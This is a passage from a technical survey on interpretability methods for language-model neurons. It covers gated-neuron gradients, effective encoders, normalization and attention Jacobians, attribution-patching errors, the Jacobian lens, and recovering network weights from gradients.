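The gradients at (4, 4) and (4, −4) have a cosine of 0, so they look like two unrelated directions. The cosine is 0.86 between the gradients at (4, 1) and (4, 4), and 0.88 between those at (4, 1) and (4, −1). With exact Swish values instead of the approximation, the three cosines are −0.07, 0.85 and 0.87. As u increases from −4 to 4, the gradient turns continuously through about 90 degrees. The possible gradients therefore cover a continuous range of directions, and the observed gradients form clusters only if the data concentrate in some parts of that range and avoid others.

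Inputs that close the gate distort the estimated directions more in a gated neuron than in a plain one, because their gradients can point in different directions from those of open-gate inputs. At (−8, 4), a Swish-gated neuron has the gradient (−0.009, −0.003), which is about 600 times shorter than the gradient at (4, 4) and points almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.89. Scaling both gradients to length one before clustering removes the information that the first is negligible.

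### One direction for each sign

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a gated neuron has one input direction for its positive activations, w_in + w_gate, and another for its negative ones, w_in − w_gate. They call these the neuron's effective encoders and treat each neuron as two features.

The argument starts from strong activations, where the gate is usually open and σ(g) is close to g. The neuron then approximately computes the product gu. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that compute exactly this product, with no activation function at all. They write it as

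gu = xᵀ(w_gate w_inᵀ)x

and point out that only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the result. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, and for weights of equal length they are w_in + w_gate and w_in − w_gate. The same fact is visible in the identity

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)².

Among inputs of a fixed length, the product is therefore largest along w_in + w_gate or its opposite, and most negative along w_in − w_gate or its opposite. In a real gated neuron the gate is closed when g is strongly negative, so the only strong input patterns left are w_in + w_gate for positive activations and w_gate − w_in for negative ones. The second pattern is the reverse of the effective encoder w_in − w_gate, because the encoder follows the gradient, which points towards higher activation and so away from the inputs that make the activation most negative. The gradient lies exactly along an effective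 encoder only when |u| = g.

Equal weight lengths matter more here than orthogonality. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that the two effective encoders are nearly orthogonal because w_in and w_gate are, but the product

(w_in + w_gate) · (w_in − w_gate) = |w_in|² − |w_gate|²

does not involve the angle between the weights. If one weight vector is twice as long as the other and the two are orthogonal, the effective encoders have a cosine of 0.6 in absolute value. For weights of unequal length, the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix are the sum and difference of the weights after scaling each to length one.

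Shabalin and Piotrowski state the remaining assumption, that g and |u| are comparable in size. It follows from the fan that if one is twice the other, the gradient still has a cosine of 0.95 with the effective encoder. A factor of four lowers it to 0.86, and the limit for very unequal values is 0.71. The sign of the activation is also a poor guide to the gradient when |u| is small. Splitting by sign separates (g, u) = (4, 1) from (4, −1) and groups it with (4, 4), although its gradient is slightly closer to that of (4, −1).

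Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the prediction on 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Each neuron's mean encoder angle over strong activations roughly matched the prediction. In the neuron whose values of g and u they plot, strong activations have an open gate, and positive and negative u are about equally common. The mean angles show the centre of each half of the fan but not its width, because a neuron with half of its gradients at 15° and half at 75° also has a mean angle of 45°.

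Even so, selecting strong activations should narrow the fan. Suppose that the gate is a ReLU, so that σ(g) = g exactly when it is open, and that g and u are independent standard normal variables. On the inputs with an open gate, the gradients then point evenly in every direction of a half-plane, with no clusters. If θ is the gradient's angle from w_in and r² = g² + u², the activation is

gu = ½r² sin 2θ.

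For a given r, its absolute value is largest at θ = 45° and −45°. A cutoff on the activation therefore removes mostly inputs from the middle and the edges of the fan:

| Inputs kept | Share of open-gate inputs | Spread of angles around 45° or −45° (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26° |
| Absolute activation above 1 | 21% | 17° |
| Absolute activation above 4 | 0.65% | 12° |

The two groups in the last row are well separated, even though the distribution of g and u has no clusters. They would appear in any sample of top activations, and on their own they are not evidence that the neuron detects two distinct things. Their positions also depend on the data. If u varies three times as much as g, because the layer's inputs vary more along w_in, the groups move to about 72° and −72°, and the cosine with the effective encoders falls to 0.89.

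Transcoders provide indirect support. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many transcoder features that match an effective encoder and also write to the model in nearly the same direction as the neuron. Their cutoff for a match is a cosine of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. However, if w_in and w_gate are orthogonal and equal in length, each has a cosine of 0.71 with w_in + w_gate, so a feature can pass the cutoff by reading only one of them. The matches are therefore stronger evidence for the plane spanned by the two weight vectors than for a particular direction within it. When they compare individual neurons with the Jacobian of the whole layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski use the exact gradient at each input instead of the fixed sum or difference.

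### The two weights as separate readers

Gerstner and Schütze treat w_gate and w_in separately. In one of their illustrations, w_in represents the word "review" and w_gate represents the expectation that a verb comes next. The gate sets a condition, and the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output. If the condition is clearly met or clearly unmet, and the evidence for "review" varies from weak to strong, the gradients fill much of the fan. Describing the neuron by w_in + w_gate would combine the condition with what it controls.

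Other neurons in the case studies use both weight vectors to detect the same concept, a pattern called double checking. One promotes the word "well" when g and u both indicate that "well" is a likely continuation. Two orthogonal weight vectors can detect the same concept if it lies midway between them, where it has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Requiring both g and u to be positive confines positive activations to a quarter of the plane, whereas identical gate and input weights would give positive activations on half of it. In double checking, the concept lies along w_in + w_gate, so the effective encoder describes it well. The gradients cannot distinguish between the two accounts because both describe the same plane. Distinguishing them requires examining what g and u each track across contexts.

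Splitting a neuron's activations by sign can hide patterns that appear when they are split by the signs of both g and u. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze sort activations this second way for a last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B whose output concerns the word "again" and whose gate and input weights are strongly aligned, with an absolute cosine of 0.72. On 67.7% of tokens, g is positive and u is negative, and the strongest of these activations usually precede adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17.34% of tokens, both are negative, and the strongest of these activations are the ones related to "again", for instance after "once". Swish of a mildly negative g is negative, so multiplying it by a negative u gives a positive activation. A split by activation sign therefore groups these cases with those where g and u are both positive, in which Gerstner and Schütze found no clear pattern.

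The effective encoder also predicts the wrong effect in such cases. With orthogonal weights and (g, u) = (−0.5, −3), a Swish-gated neuron has an activation of 0.57 and a gradient of (−0.78, −0.19). The gradient's cosine with w_in + w_gate is −0.85, so a small step along the positive effective encoder lowers the activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski make their claim only for strong activations. Because Swish never falls below −0.28, an activation with a closed gate is strong only if |u| is very large.

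### Finite changes

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but tests of a read direction usually involve a larger one, such as removing a feature. For a ReLU neuron at z = 1, the gradient predicts that lowering z by 3 will lower the activation by 3. The activation actually falls by 1 and stops at zero. For a gated neuron with an open gate, the exact change in the product is

(g + Δg)(u + Δu) − gu = uΔg + gΔu + ΔgΔu.

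The gradient includes the first two terms but not the third. At (4, 4), setting both g and u to zero lowers the activation by 16, but the gradient predicts a fall of 32. Methods that multiply gradients by inputs therefore count a product twice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) corrects for this in gated layers by halving the gradients that pass through the product. At the neuron's own input, halving shortens every gradient without changing its direction. At an earlier site, it can also change the direction, because some paths to the neuron pass through more gated layers than others.

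The gradient at an input can also be zero even though the function's output changed on the way to that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the function rises from 0 to 1, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat above x = 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the term "saturation" for this flattening of the output around the input. A neuron whose own activation function has no upper limit can still saturate in this way if a unit in an earlier layer has stopped responding.

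The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

ḡ = average of ∇a(x′ + α(x − x′)) for α from 0 to 1.

They multiply each entry of ḡ by the corresponding entry of x − x′ and prove that the products add up to exactly a(x) − a(x′). In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. In practice, they approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

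Averaging the gradient along a path cannot add a direction at a neuron's own input, but it can make existing directions harder to see. The average is still a multiple of w for a plain neuron, and it stays in the plane of w_gate and w_in for a gated one. For the product gu, the average along a straight path equals the gradient at the midpoint. If the path starts from zero, this is half the gradient at the input, which is why halving works. On a path from (g, u) = (4, −4) to (4, 4), the midpoint is (4, 0) and the average is 4w_in. This average predicts the change of 32 exactly, but it points midway between the gradients at the two ends, which are orthogonal. An average that starts from a distant baseline is therefore better suited to measuring an effect than to counting the directions that matter near each input.

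Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far gradients mispredict the effects of finite changes inside language models. They replaced the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value on an altered prompt, then compared the true effect on the log-probability of the correct next token with the gradient's prediction. In the name task, the model chooses between two people mentioned in a sentence, and the altered prompt swaps names. In the factual task, the alteration is a random token. They report errors for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

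| Model and task | Gradient | With second-order term | Average over 10 points on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 63.91 |

The second-order term adds the effect of curvature at the starting point, which for gu is the missing ΔgΔu. In Pythia-410M, it made the name task worse because the change was too large for a single quadratic correction. Averaging along the path helped greatly in two of these cases and only slightly in the two factual ones. An exact average has no error in principle, so the ten-point results depend on more than the choice of path. Using more points does not always reduce the error. On Pythia's name task, the error with 35 points was no lower than with ten.

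These are gradients of the model's output with respect to a component, whereas counting read directions uses gradients of a neuron with respect to an input site. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from nonlinearities between the component and the output, and that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole path from the component to the output. By the same reasoning, the single-neuron formulas help predict the effect of finite changes at the neuron's own input, but are little help in predicting the errors when many layers lie between the input site and the neuron.

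Averaging over more contexts may not remove such errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign across prompts. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a factual task, they measured the true effects on a few prompts and used them to correct the averages on new prompts, which reduced the error of those averages by 75% to 79%. If errors recur in the same way for a neuron's read directions, a few test perturbations of realistic size may be enough to reveal them.

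## Differentiating through normalization, attention and earlier layers

A plain neuron has the same read direction in every context when the input site is the normalized vector that enters its layer. If the input site is instead the residual stream just before normalization, the direction varies with context, because the gradient then includes the derivative of the normalization divisor.

### The derivative of a normalization step

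Let s be the residual stream vector with d entries, |s| its length, and ŝ = s/|s| the vector of length one in the same direction. RMSNorm computes y = s/r, where r = |s|/√d is the root mean square of the entries. The quotient rule gives

∂yᵢ/∂sⱼ = (1/r)(δᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/|s|²),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) proves an equivalent formula entry by entry. Written as a matrix, the Jacobian is

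J = (1/r)(I − ŝŝᵀ).

The bracket is a projection that removes only the component of a vector along s, so changing the stream's length does not change y.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, which amounts to multiplying s by P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of ones. If v = Ps is the centred stream, v̂ its direction and r now its root mean square, the chain rule gives

J = (1/r)(P − v̂v̂ᵀ).

*KiteNorm* (2026) derives this in the same order and proves that the bracketed term is again an orthogonal projection, because v is orthogonal to the vector of ones. LayerNorm therefore removes two directions, while RMSNorm removes one.

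Both steps then multiply each entry by a learned gain. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) includes the gain in the Jacobian as a diagonal matrix, but for simplicity, w here is the neuron's weight vector with the gains already multiplied in. The gains can change the direction of w, but the change is the same in every context. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) found that the gains within a layer of the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B were nearly equal, so the change in direction was small.

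A plain neuron's pre-activation z, the weighted sum before the activation function, is w · y plus a constant. With RMSNorm its gradient with respect to the stream is

∇z = (1/r)(w − (w · ŝ)ŝ),

which is the weight vector minus its part along the current input, rescaled. LayerNorm gives the same result with v̂ in place of ŝ and the mean of w subtracted.

### One direction that looks like several

Let the weight vector w have length one, and let c be its cosine with the input direction ŝ. The gradient points along w − cŝ. Dunefsky and Cohan prove that its cosine with w is √(1 − c²), so a single gradient points slightly away from w. Gradients from two different contexts tilt away from w in different directions, which makes them less similar to each other than either is to w.

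Suppose two inputs both have cosine c with w and share nothing else. Then ŝ₁ = cw + √(1 − c²)e₁ and ŝ₂ = cw + √(1 − c²)e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unit vectors at right angles to w and to each other. Scaled to length one, the gradients are

√(1 − c²)w − ce₁ and √(1 − c²)w − ce₂,

and their cosine is 1 − c². This is 0.91 at c = 0.3 and 0.64 at c = 0.6.

For example, suppose the stream has three coordinates, for dates, news text and recipe text, and the neuron reads only the first, so w = (1, 0, 0). A date in a news story gives s = (3, 4, 0) and a date in a recipe gives s = (3, 0, 4). Both have c = 0.6. Apart from the common factor 1/r, the gradients are (0.64, −0.48, 0) and (0.64, 0, −0.48). Clustering the gradients from many such news stories and recipes would give two groups about 50 degrees apart. Someone labelling the groups might conclude that the neuron detects dates outside news and, separately,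 dates outside recipes, although its weights on news and recipes are both zero.

If every context has its own background, the extra directions increase the rank instead. The table gives the counts for one true direction and 100 contexts whose backgrounds are all at right angles to one another. The exact rank is 100 in every row.

| c | Cosine between two gradients | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
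|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.995 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 2.41 | 9.87 |

At c = 0.3, the participation ratio is almost the same as for the neuron with a real second detector, which is active in one context out of ten.

Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of c, which some evidence suggests can be very small. Dunefsky and Cohan computed directions in the stream for three tasks (choosing a pronoun, telling C from Python, and predicting a political party), once by differentiating through LayerNorm and once by ignoring it. The cosine similarities between the two versions were 0.998, 0.999 and 0.999. If a single normalization step caused the whole difference, c was below 0.07, as in the first row of the table. They also prove that the expected angle between the two versions is small for a random direction, because in a high-dimensional space such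 a direction is nearly orthogonal to any given input.

However, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have the highest c, where the distortion is worst. This is because y always has length √d, so the pre-activation without its constant terms is |w|√d × c. In a stream with 4,096 entries and a weight vector of length one, for example, c = 0.3 gives a value of about 19. The same formula gives c from numbers the model has already computed, so c is easy to check before clustering.

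The gradients are also more similar when the inputs have more in common. If e₁ and e₂ have cosine ρ instead of being at right angles, the cosine between the gradients is 1 − c²(1 − ρ), which is 1 when the backgrounds are identical. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found that in the middle layers of one language model a single coordinate accounted for 85% of the stream's squared length on average. If that coordinate has the same sign in two contexts, their backgrounds largely coincide. The gradients are then similar, but they all understate the neuron's weight on that coordinate.

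### Freezing the scale

Multiplying the stream by any positive number leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged. The gradient must therefore be at right angles to the stream:

∇z · s = 0.

This holds however strongly the neuron is active. If we multiply the gradient by each part of the stream (the token embedding and each earlier layer's output) to get that part's contribution, the contributions therefore add up to zero. In the news example, dates contribute +0.67 and news text −0.67, although the pre-activation is 1.04. In practice the sum is only very close to zero, because implementations add a small constant ε inside the square root. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps ε in the LayerNorm Jacobian, so the projection removes slightly less than all of the part along the centred stream.

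Freezing the scale means treating r as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient becomes w/r in every context, or Pw/r with LayerNorm, so the spurious directions disappear. The contributions also add up correctly, since (w/r) · s = w · y. In the example, dates now contribute the full 1.04 and news text contributes nothing.

The frozen gradient ignores how changes in the stream alter the normalization divisor. If the news coordinate doubles from 4 to 8 while the date coordinate stays at 3, the divisor grows, which shrinks the normalized date coordinate and lowers the pre-activation from 1.04 to 0.61. The frozen gradient predicts no change. It also overstates the effect of adding more of w, because that raises the divisor too. For a small step, the true effect is 1 − c² times the predicted one, or 64% at c = 0.6.

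The directions that freezing the normalization scale removes are therefore real read directions at the unnormalized stream. They are misleading only as evidence about the neuron, because the normalization step produces them from the current input and would do the same for any other weight vector. It makes sense to freeze the scale when counting what a neuron detects, but it is better to leave it free when predicting the effect of adding a large vector to the stream.

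### Moving back through earlier layers

A neuron's own normalization step can add only variations on one weight vector. The layers before it can add new directions. Each layer k updates the stream by s_{k+1} = s_k + f_k(s_k), so its Jacobian is

J_k = I + ∂f_k/∂s_k.

If the neuron is in layer L and g_L is its gradient at the stream entering that layer, the gradient at an earlier layer ℓ is

g_ℓ = J_ℓᵀ J_{ℓ+1}ᵀ … J_{L−1}ᵀ g_L.

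This is the weight vector passed back through every layer in between. The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, which carries the stream past each layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path from the site to the neuron, because a path can go through or skip each layer. The direct path, which skips every layer, gives the term g_L. With 20 layers there are more than a million other terms, and their sizes depend on the context.

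Let q be the vector that arrives at some layer from above. If the layer contains a plain neuron with weight vector u, output vector v and pre-activation z′, that neuron passes back

(q · v)σ′(z′)u,

up to the scale of the normalization. For a ReLU neuron, the slope σ′(z′) switches u on or off, as it did for the dog and violin detectors. A gated neuron passes back a changing mixture of its two weight vectors instead.

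Attention makes the gradient vary in two ways. An attention head computes a weighted average over earlier tokens. Token i has weight Aᵢ, and the head multiplies the token's vector xᵢ by a fixed matrix W_OV before adding it to the average. If the weights are frozen, the gradient with respect to xᵢ is

Aᵢ W_OVᵀ q.

The direction W_OVᵀ q is the same for every token, and for every context with the same q. The attention weight affects only its length. But a layer has many heads, each with its own matrix, so their combined direction changes as their attention shifts. Dunefsky and Cohan use this frozen form to get directions directly from the weights, by multiplying the matrices of successive heads along a chosen path.

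The attention weights themselves also depend on the tokens. The head compares the current token x_t with each earlier token, using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. It divides the resulting scores by √d_k, where d_k is the size of the query vectors, and converts them to weights with the softmax function. Let mᵢ = q · W_OV xᵢ be what token i supplies towards the neuron, and let m̄ be the average of these values under the attention weights. For an earlier token, differentiating the softmax adds the term

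Aᵢ(mᵢ − m̄) W_KᵀW_Q x_t / √d_k.

This term is the effect of making the head attend more to token i. Its direction depends on the attending token, x_t, so it varies between contexts even for a single head. The term is largest when attention is divided. Suppose two tokens supply 2 and 0. If each has a weight of 0.5, the factor Aᵢ(mᵢ − m̄) for the first token is 0.5. If the first has a weight of 0.99, the factor is only 0.02, even though almost all of the head's output now comes from that token.

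Since attention moves information between positions, the full gradient contains a separate vector for every token in the context. A researcher has to decide whether to cluster only the vector at the neuron's own position, pool the vectors from all positions, or compare matching positions. For a neuron that responds to "New York", the gradient may be simple at "York" and vary with context mostly at "New".

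A direction computed with frozen attention can be correct even when the effect size it predicts is wrong. Dunefsky and Cohan tested one such direction on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the name was male or female. They measured how strongly the model favoured occupations associated with women, and the average score was −2.9 for the male names and 5.0 for the female names. They then changed the residual stream at each male name along the computed direction, by the amount that would match the female score if the model were linear. This closed only 30% of the gap. Doubling the change closed 98% of it, so the second half of the doubled change had more effect than the first.

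### What the frozen components do to a cluster

Freezing the normalization scale or the attention pattern simplifies a gradient without changing how it passes through neurons. Other methods also freeze parts of the activation function, and for a gated neuron they give different gradients for the same two inputs. The table lists each gradient's coefficients on w_gate and w_in, where g is again the weighted sum inside the gate and u is the other weighted sum.

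| Method | At (g, u) = (4, 4) | At (g, u) = (4, −4) | Cosine, if the weights are orthogonal and equal in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | (4.21, 3.93) | (−4.21, 3.93) | −0.07 |
| RelP | (1.96, 1.96) | (−1.96, 1.96) | 0 |
| Detached Jacobian | (0, 3.93) | (0, 3.93) | 1 |

A full gradient measures the effect of a small change through every path, including its effects on the norm of the residual stream and on where a head attends. When full gradients are clustered, contexts in the same cluster are sensitive to the same small changes. This helps predict the effects of interventions, but a cluster may reflect what the attention heads compare more than the information they pass on. With attention and normalization frozen, a cluster contains contexts in which information reaches the neuron by the same routes, but the gradients omit how those routes were selected.

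RelP is a relevance rule, a method for dividing an output into contributions from earlier units. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time and applied it to individual neurons. RelP freezes the attention weights, the normalization scale and the sigmoid in Swish, which is the factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies z. It also halves gradients that pass through a product, as described earlier for gated layers, so that the contributions at each layer add up to the same total. Freezing the sigmoid replaces the slope of Swish at z with its average slope between zero and z, which is always positive. At z = −2, for example, RelP uses a slope of 0.12 where the true slope is −0.09. Clusters of RelP gradients therefore do not split a plain Swish neuron into w and −w, but the sign of a small effect can be wrong. When RelP gradients are multiplied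 by the inputs, each cluster contains contexts in which the same sources supply the activation.

The best evidence for RelP comes from finding which neurons matter to a model's output. On the subject-verb agreement test described earlier, Arora and colleagues chose a set of neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Choosing neurons with RelP worked better with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten. All the final tests used the original model with nothing frozen, which guards against directions that work only in the simplified model. These results don't show that RelP also gives the right number of read directions for a single neuron, because ranking neurons by their effects is a different task.

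Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* uses the name "detached Jacobian" for the frozen Jacobian described earlier, which reproduces a model's output at a single input. The paper reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ at double precision, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. This method freezes the most, including a gated neuron's entire gate. Each row of the Jacobian contains one last-layer unit's weights on the input embeddings. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" in Llama 3.2 3B, the rows with the largest norms correspond to tokens such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is". Clustering a unit's rows across contexts would group contexts in which the same weighting of the embeddings adds up to the unit's activation.

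Exact reconstruction does not show that the weighting is right. A single activation gives one equation for the row's thousands of entries, so infinitely many rows satisfy it. In the table above, RelP and the detached Jacobian both reproduce the gated neuron's activation exactly at both inputs, yet RelP finds two directions at right angles and the detached Jacobian finds one. Freezing the other factor of the product instead would also reproduce the activation exactly, but would leave only w_gate. The number of directions found therefore depends on how the method treats the product.

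### Noise in deep networks

Even with a fixed choice of frozen components, gradients become harder to interpret as the site moves further from the neuron. The gradient is a product of many Jacobians, so small differences between contexts build up. Suppose 90% of each layer's squared effect on the gradient is common to two contexts, and the rest is random and independent between them. Two gradients that start out identical would then have a cosine of about 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 after twenty layers.

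This resembles chaotic systems, in which nearby starting points move apart. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes attention and MLP layers as stretching small differences, and normalization as folding them back by removing the change in length and dividing by the size of the stream. Folding keeps the differences from growing without limit, but the gradients at two nearby inputs can still differ.

One way to measure the noise is to compute the gradient on slightly altered copies of a single context. If these gradients differ from one another as much as gradients from unrelated contexts do, the clusters at that site have little to do with what triggers the neuron. Averaging the gradient over the copies reduces the noise but also blurs the boundaries between real clusters.

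A deep product of Jacobians also loses information about the neuron itself. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer Jacobians on 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They then measured the entropy rank of the Jacobians' product, using the squared singular values as shares. In Llama, the last layer alone had a rank of about 436, out of 4,096 dimensions. The product across all layers had a rank of only 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. Training causes most of this collapse, since OLMo's rank was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards.

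For a neuron near the end of the network, the gradient at the first layer is the transpose of such a product multiplied by the neuron's weight vector. If a few directions dominate the product, most weight vectors will give gradients that lie largely along those directions, so two unrelated neurons could appear to have the same read directions. A useful control is to repeat the calculation with random weight vectors in the same contexts and disregard any cluster that also appears for them. The entropy rank measures where most of the energy lies, so a neuron may still depend on weaker directions that contribute little to the gradient.

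Both problems affect sites close to the neuron less. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama, the norm of the part of the Jacobian not due to the skip connection was 0.96 times that of the whole Jacobian in early layers and 0.52 times in late ones. A weight vector therefore keeps more of its original direction when passed back through a late layer than through an early one.

### Measured variation between contexts

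Wang and Reid measured how much Jacobians vary between contexts in Mamba-2, a language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. They picked one random token position from each of 200 Wikipedia passages and computed the exact Jacobian there from an intermediate layer to the last of the model's 64 layers. They then averaged the cosine between pairs of Jacobians from different passages, treating each matrix as one long vector.

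| Layer | Mean cosine between contexts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 |
| 32 | 0.161 |
| 56 | 0.537 |

Jacobians from the first layer have almost nothing in common across contexts, while those from layer 56 are fairly similar. Part of this increase in similarity would occur even if the layers' own computations had nothing in common across contexts, because the skip connection contributes the same identity matrix in every context and only a few layers remain after layer 56.

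The Jacobians vary across contexts mainly on the input side. At layer 0, Wang and Reid found 16 output directions that captured 66% of the Jacobians' energy across all contexts. The best 16 shared input directions captured only 7%, compared with about 0.6% for random ones. Small changes at the first layer thus tend to affect the same few directions at the end of the network, but which changes do so depends heavily on the context. Input gradients are made from the rows of these matrices, so they are on the input side, where the variation is greater.

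These figures cover whole Jacobians, and an individual neuron could be more consistent than the average. They also come from a model without attention. As a baseline, though, two gradients at an early site normally have a low cosine, so a low cosine there is weak evidence that the neuron has two separate triggers.

### Averaging over contexts with the Jacobian lens

One way to handle this variation between individual Jacobians is to average them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words a language model is likely to produce. For each layer, they average the Jacobian from the residual stream at one token to the final residual stream at the same token and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The resulting matrix J̄, together with the model's output weights,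 gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. They call this the Jacobian lens.

The reason for averaging is that a Jacobian from a single passage mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word, and the use it is making of the concept in that passage. The average keeps the first and suppresses the second. For a neuron, the same operation would replace its gradients g with their mean ḡ. The gradient outer-product matrix shows exactly what this loses:

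average of ggᵀ = ḡḡᵀ + covariance of g.

The average keeps only the first term, which has rank 1. The covariance contains all the variation between contexts, so counting the directions requires it. For the neuron with a common dog detector and a rare violin detector, the average is (0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂)/√2, a single vector that is mostly the dog detector's direction, u₁.

Averaging preserves more of the Jacobians when they are similar across contexts. If Jacobians of equal length have a mean cosine of 0.033, as at the first layer of Mamba-2, the average of a very large sample retains about 3% of their squared length. At layer 56 it would retain about 54%. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the Claude models they studied, which is consistent with the Jacobians having little in common across contexts at that depth.

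In later layers, the shared part is useful. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts that require the model to work out an unstated intermediate concept, such as the planet Mars in a question about the colour of a planet. A lens averaged over only ten passages recovered these concepts better than two existing methods did. On prompts with several steps of reasoning, removing the lens's directions from the stream changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other methods' directions. Wang and Reid confirmed the advantage on all six types of task in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer. In Nemotron-3.5, which combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, the lens beat the simpler of the two methods on only one of six task types.

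Gurnee and colleagues also tried freezing the attention patterns, and the lens recovered concepts about as well as before. Freezing attention may still harm clustering, because the term from changing attention depends on the current token. Much of that term may cancel in an average over many passages, but each separate gradient contains it in full. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some Jacobians are far larger than the rest, though using medians or removing outliers changed the results little. Without similar precautions or scaling each gradient to length one, a few extreme contexts could supply most of the energy in a gradient outer-product matrix.

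An average can be dominated by a component that isn't typical of any context. When Wang and Reid fitted a Jacobian lens to Mamba-2, a single direction pair accounted for between 51% and 86% of the lens's squared size in the first 24 layers. That component only weakly matched the Jacobians of individual new passages. The two are not strictly comparable, because the lens includes effects on later tokens and the individual Jacobians do not. Wang and Reid could not determine where the component came from.

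## Tests on networks whose directions are known

Nobody knows in advance how many directions a neuron in a trained language model reads from an early layer, so an estimated count can't be checked against a correct answer. Small networks can provide a correct answer, because researchers can choose the weights themselves or train the network on a function they designed.

### Recovering weight vectors from jumps in the gradient

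Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that someone who sees only a two-layer ReLU network's outputs and input gradients can reconstruct it. The network computes

f(x) = sum of wᵢ[aᵢ · x]₊ over h hidden units,

where the aᵢ are unknown vectors of length one. The algorithm draws a random line through the input space and searches along it, by repeated halving, for two nearby points with different gradients. If the points are close enough, only one unit has switched between them, and the jump in the gradient is wᵢaᵢ or its negative. A random line crosses each unit's boundary once, so h searches find every unit.

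For example, let a₁ = (1, 0) with w₁ = 1, and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with w₂ = 2. Along the line x = (t, −1), the gradient takes three values.

| t | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | none | (0, 0) |
| 0 to 1.33 | first | (1, 0) |
| Above 1.33 | both | (2.2, 1.6) |

The differences between neighbouring rows are (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), which are exactly w₁a₁ and w₂a₂. Clustering the nonzero gradients would also give two directions, but one of them, (2.2, 1.6), is the sum of both units' vectors. This problem gets worse with more units. A line that crosses 20 boundaries has 21 gradients, and most of them are sums of many units' vectors.

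The gradient jumps by the same amount whichever side of its boundary a unit is active on. If the first unit were [−x₁]₊, it would switch off at t = 0 instead of on, but the gradient would still jump by (1, 0). Milli and colleagues determine the signs with 2h evaluations of the network's output. The whole procedure takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the input's dimension. Using only outputs, without gradients, multiplies that by roughly the number of input dimensions.

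The theorem assumes that the aᵢ are linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than input dimensions. Only the step that determines the signs depends on this assumption. The search for jumps needs only that no two of the vectors lie on the same line. This condition excludes the four-unit network described earlier, whose jumps cancel in pairs.

The experiments in the same paper train a new network to match the original's outputs and gradients, then score its accuracy on 10,000 test images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. The experiments don't measure whether the copy recovers the original's weights, and it could classify well with quite different hidden directions.

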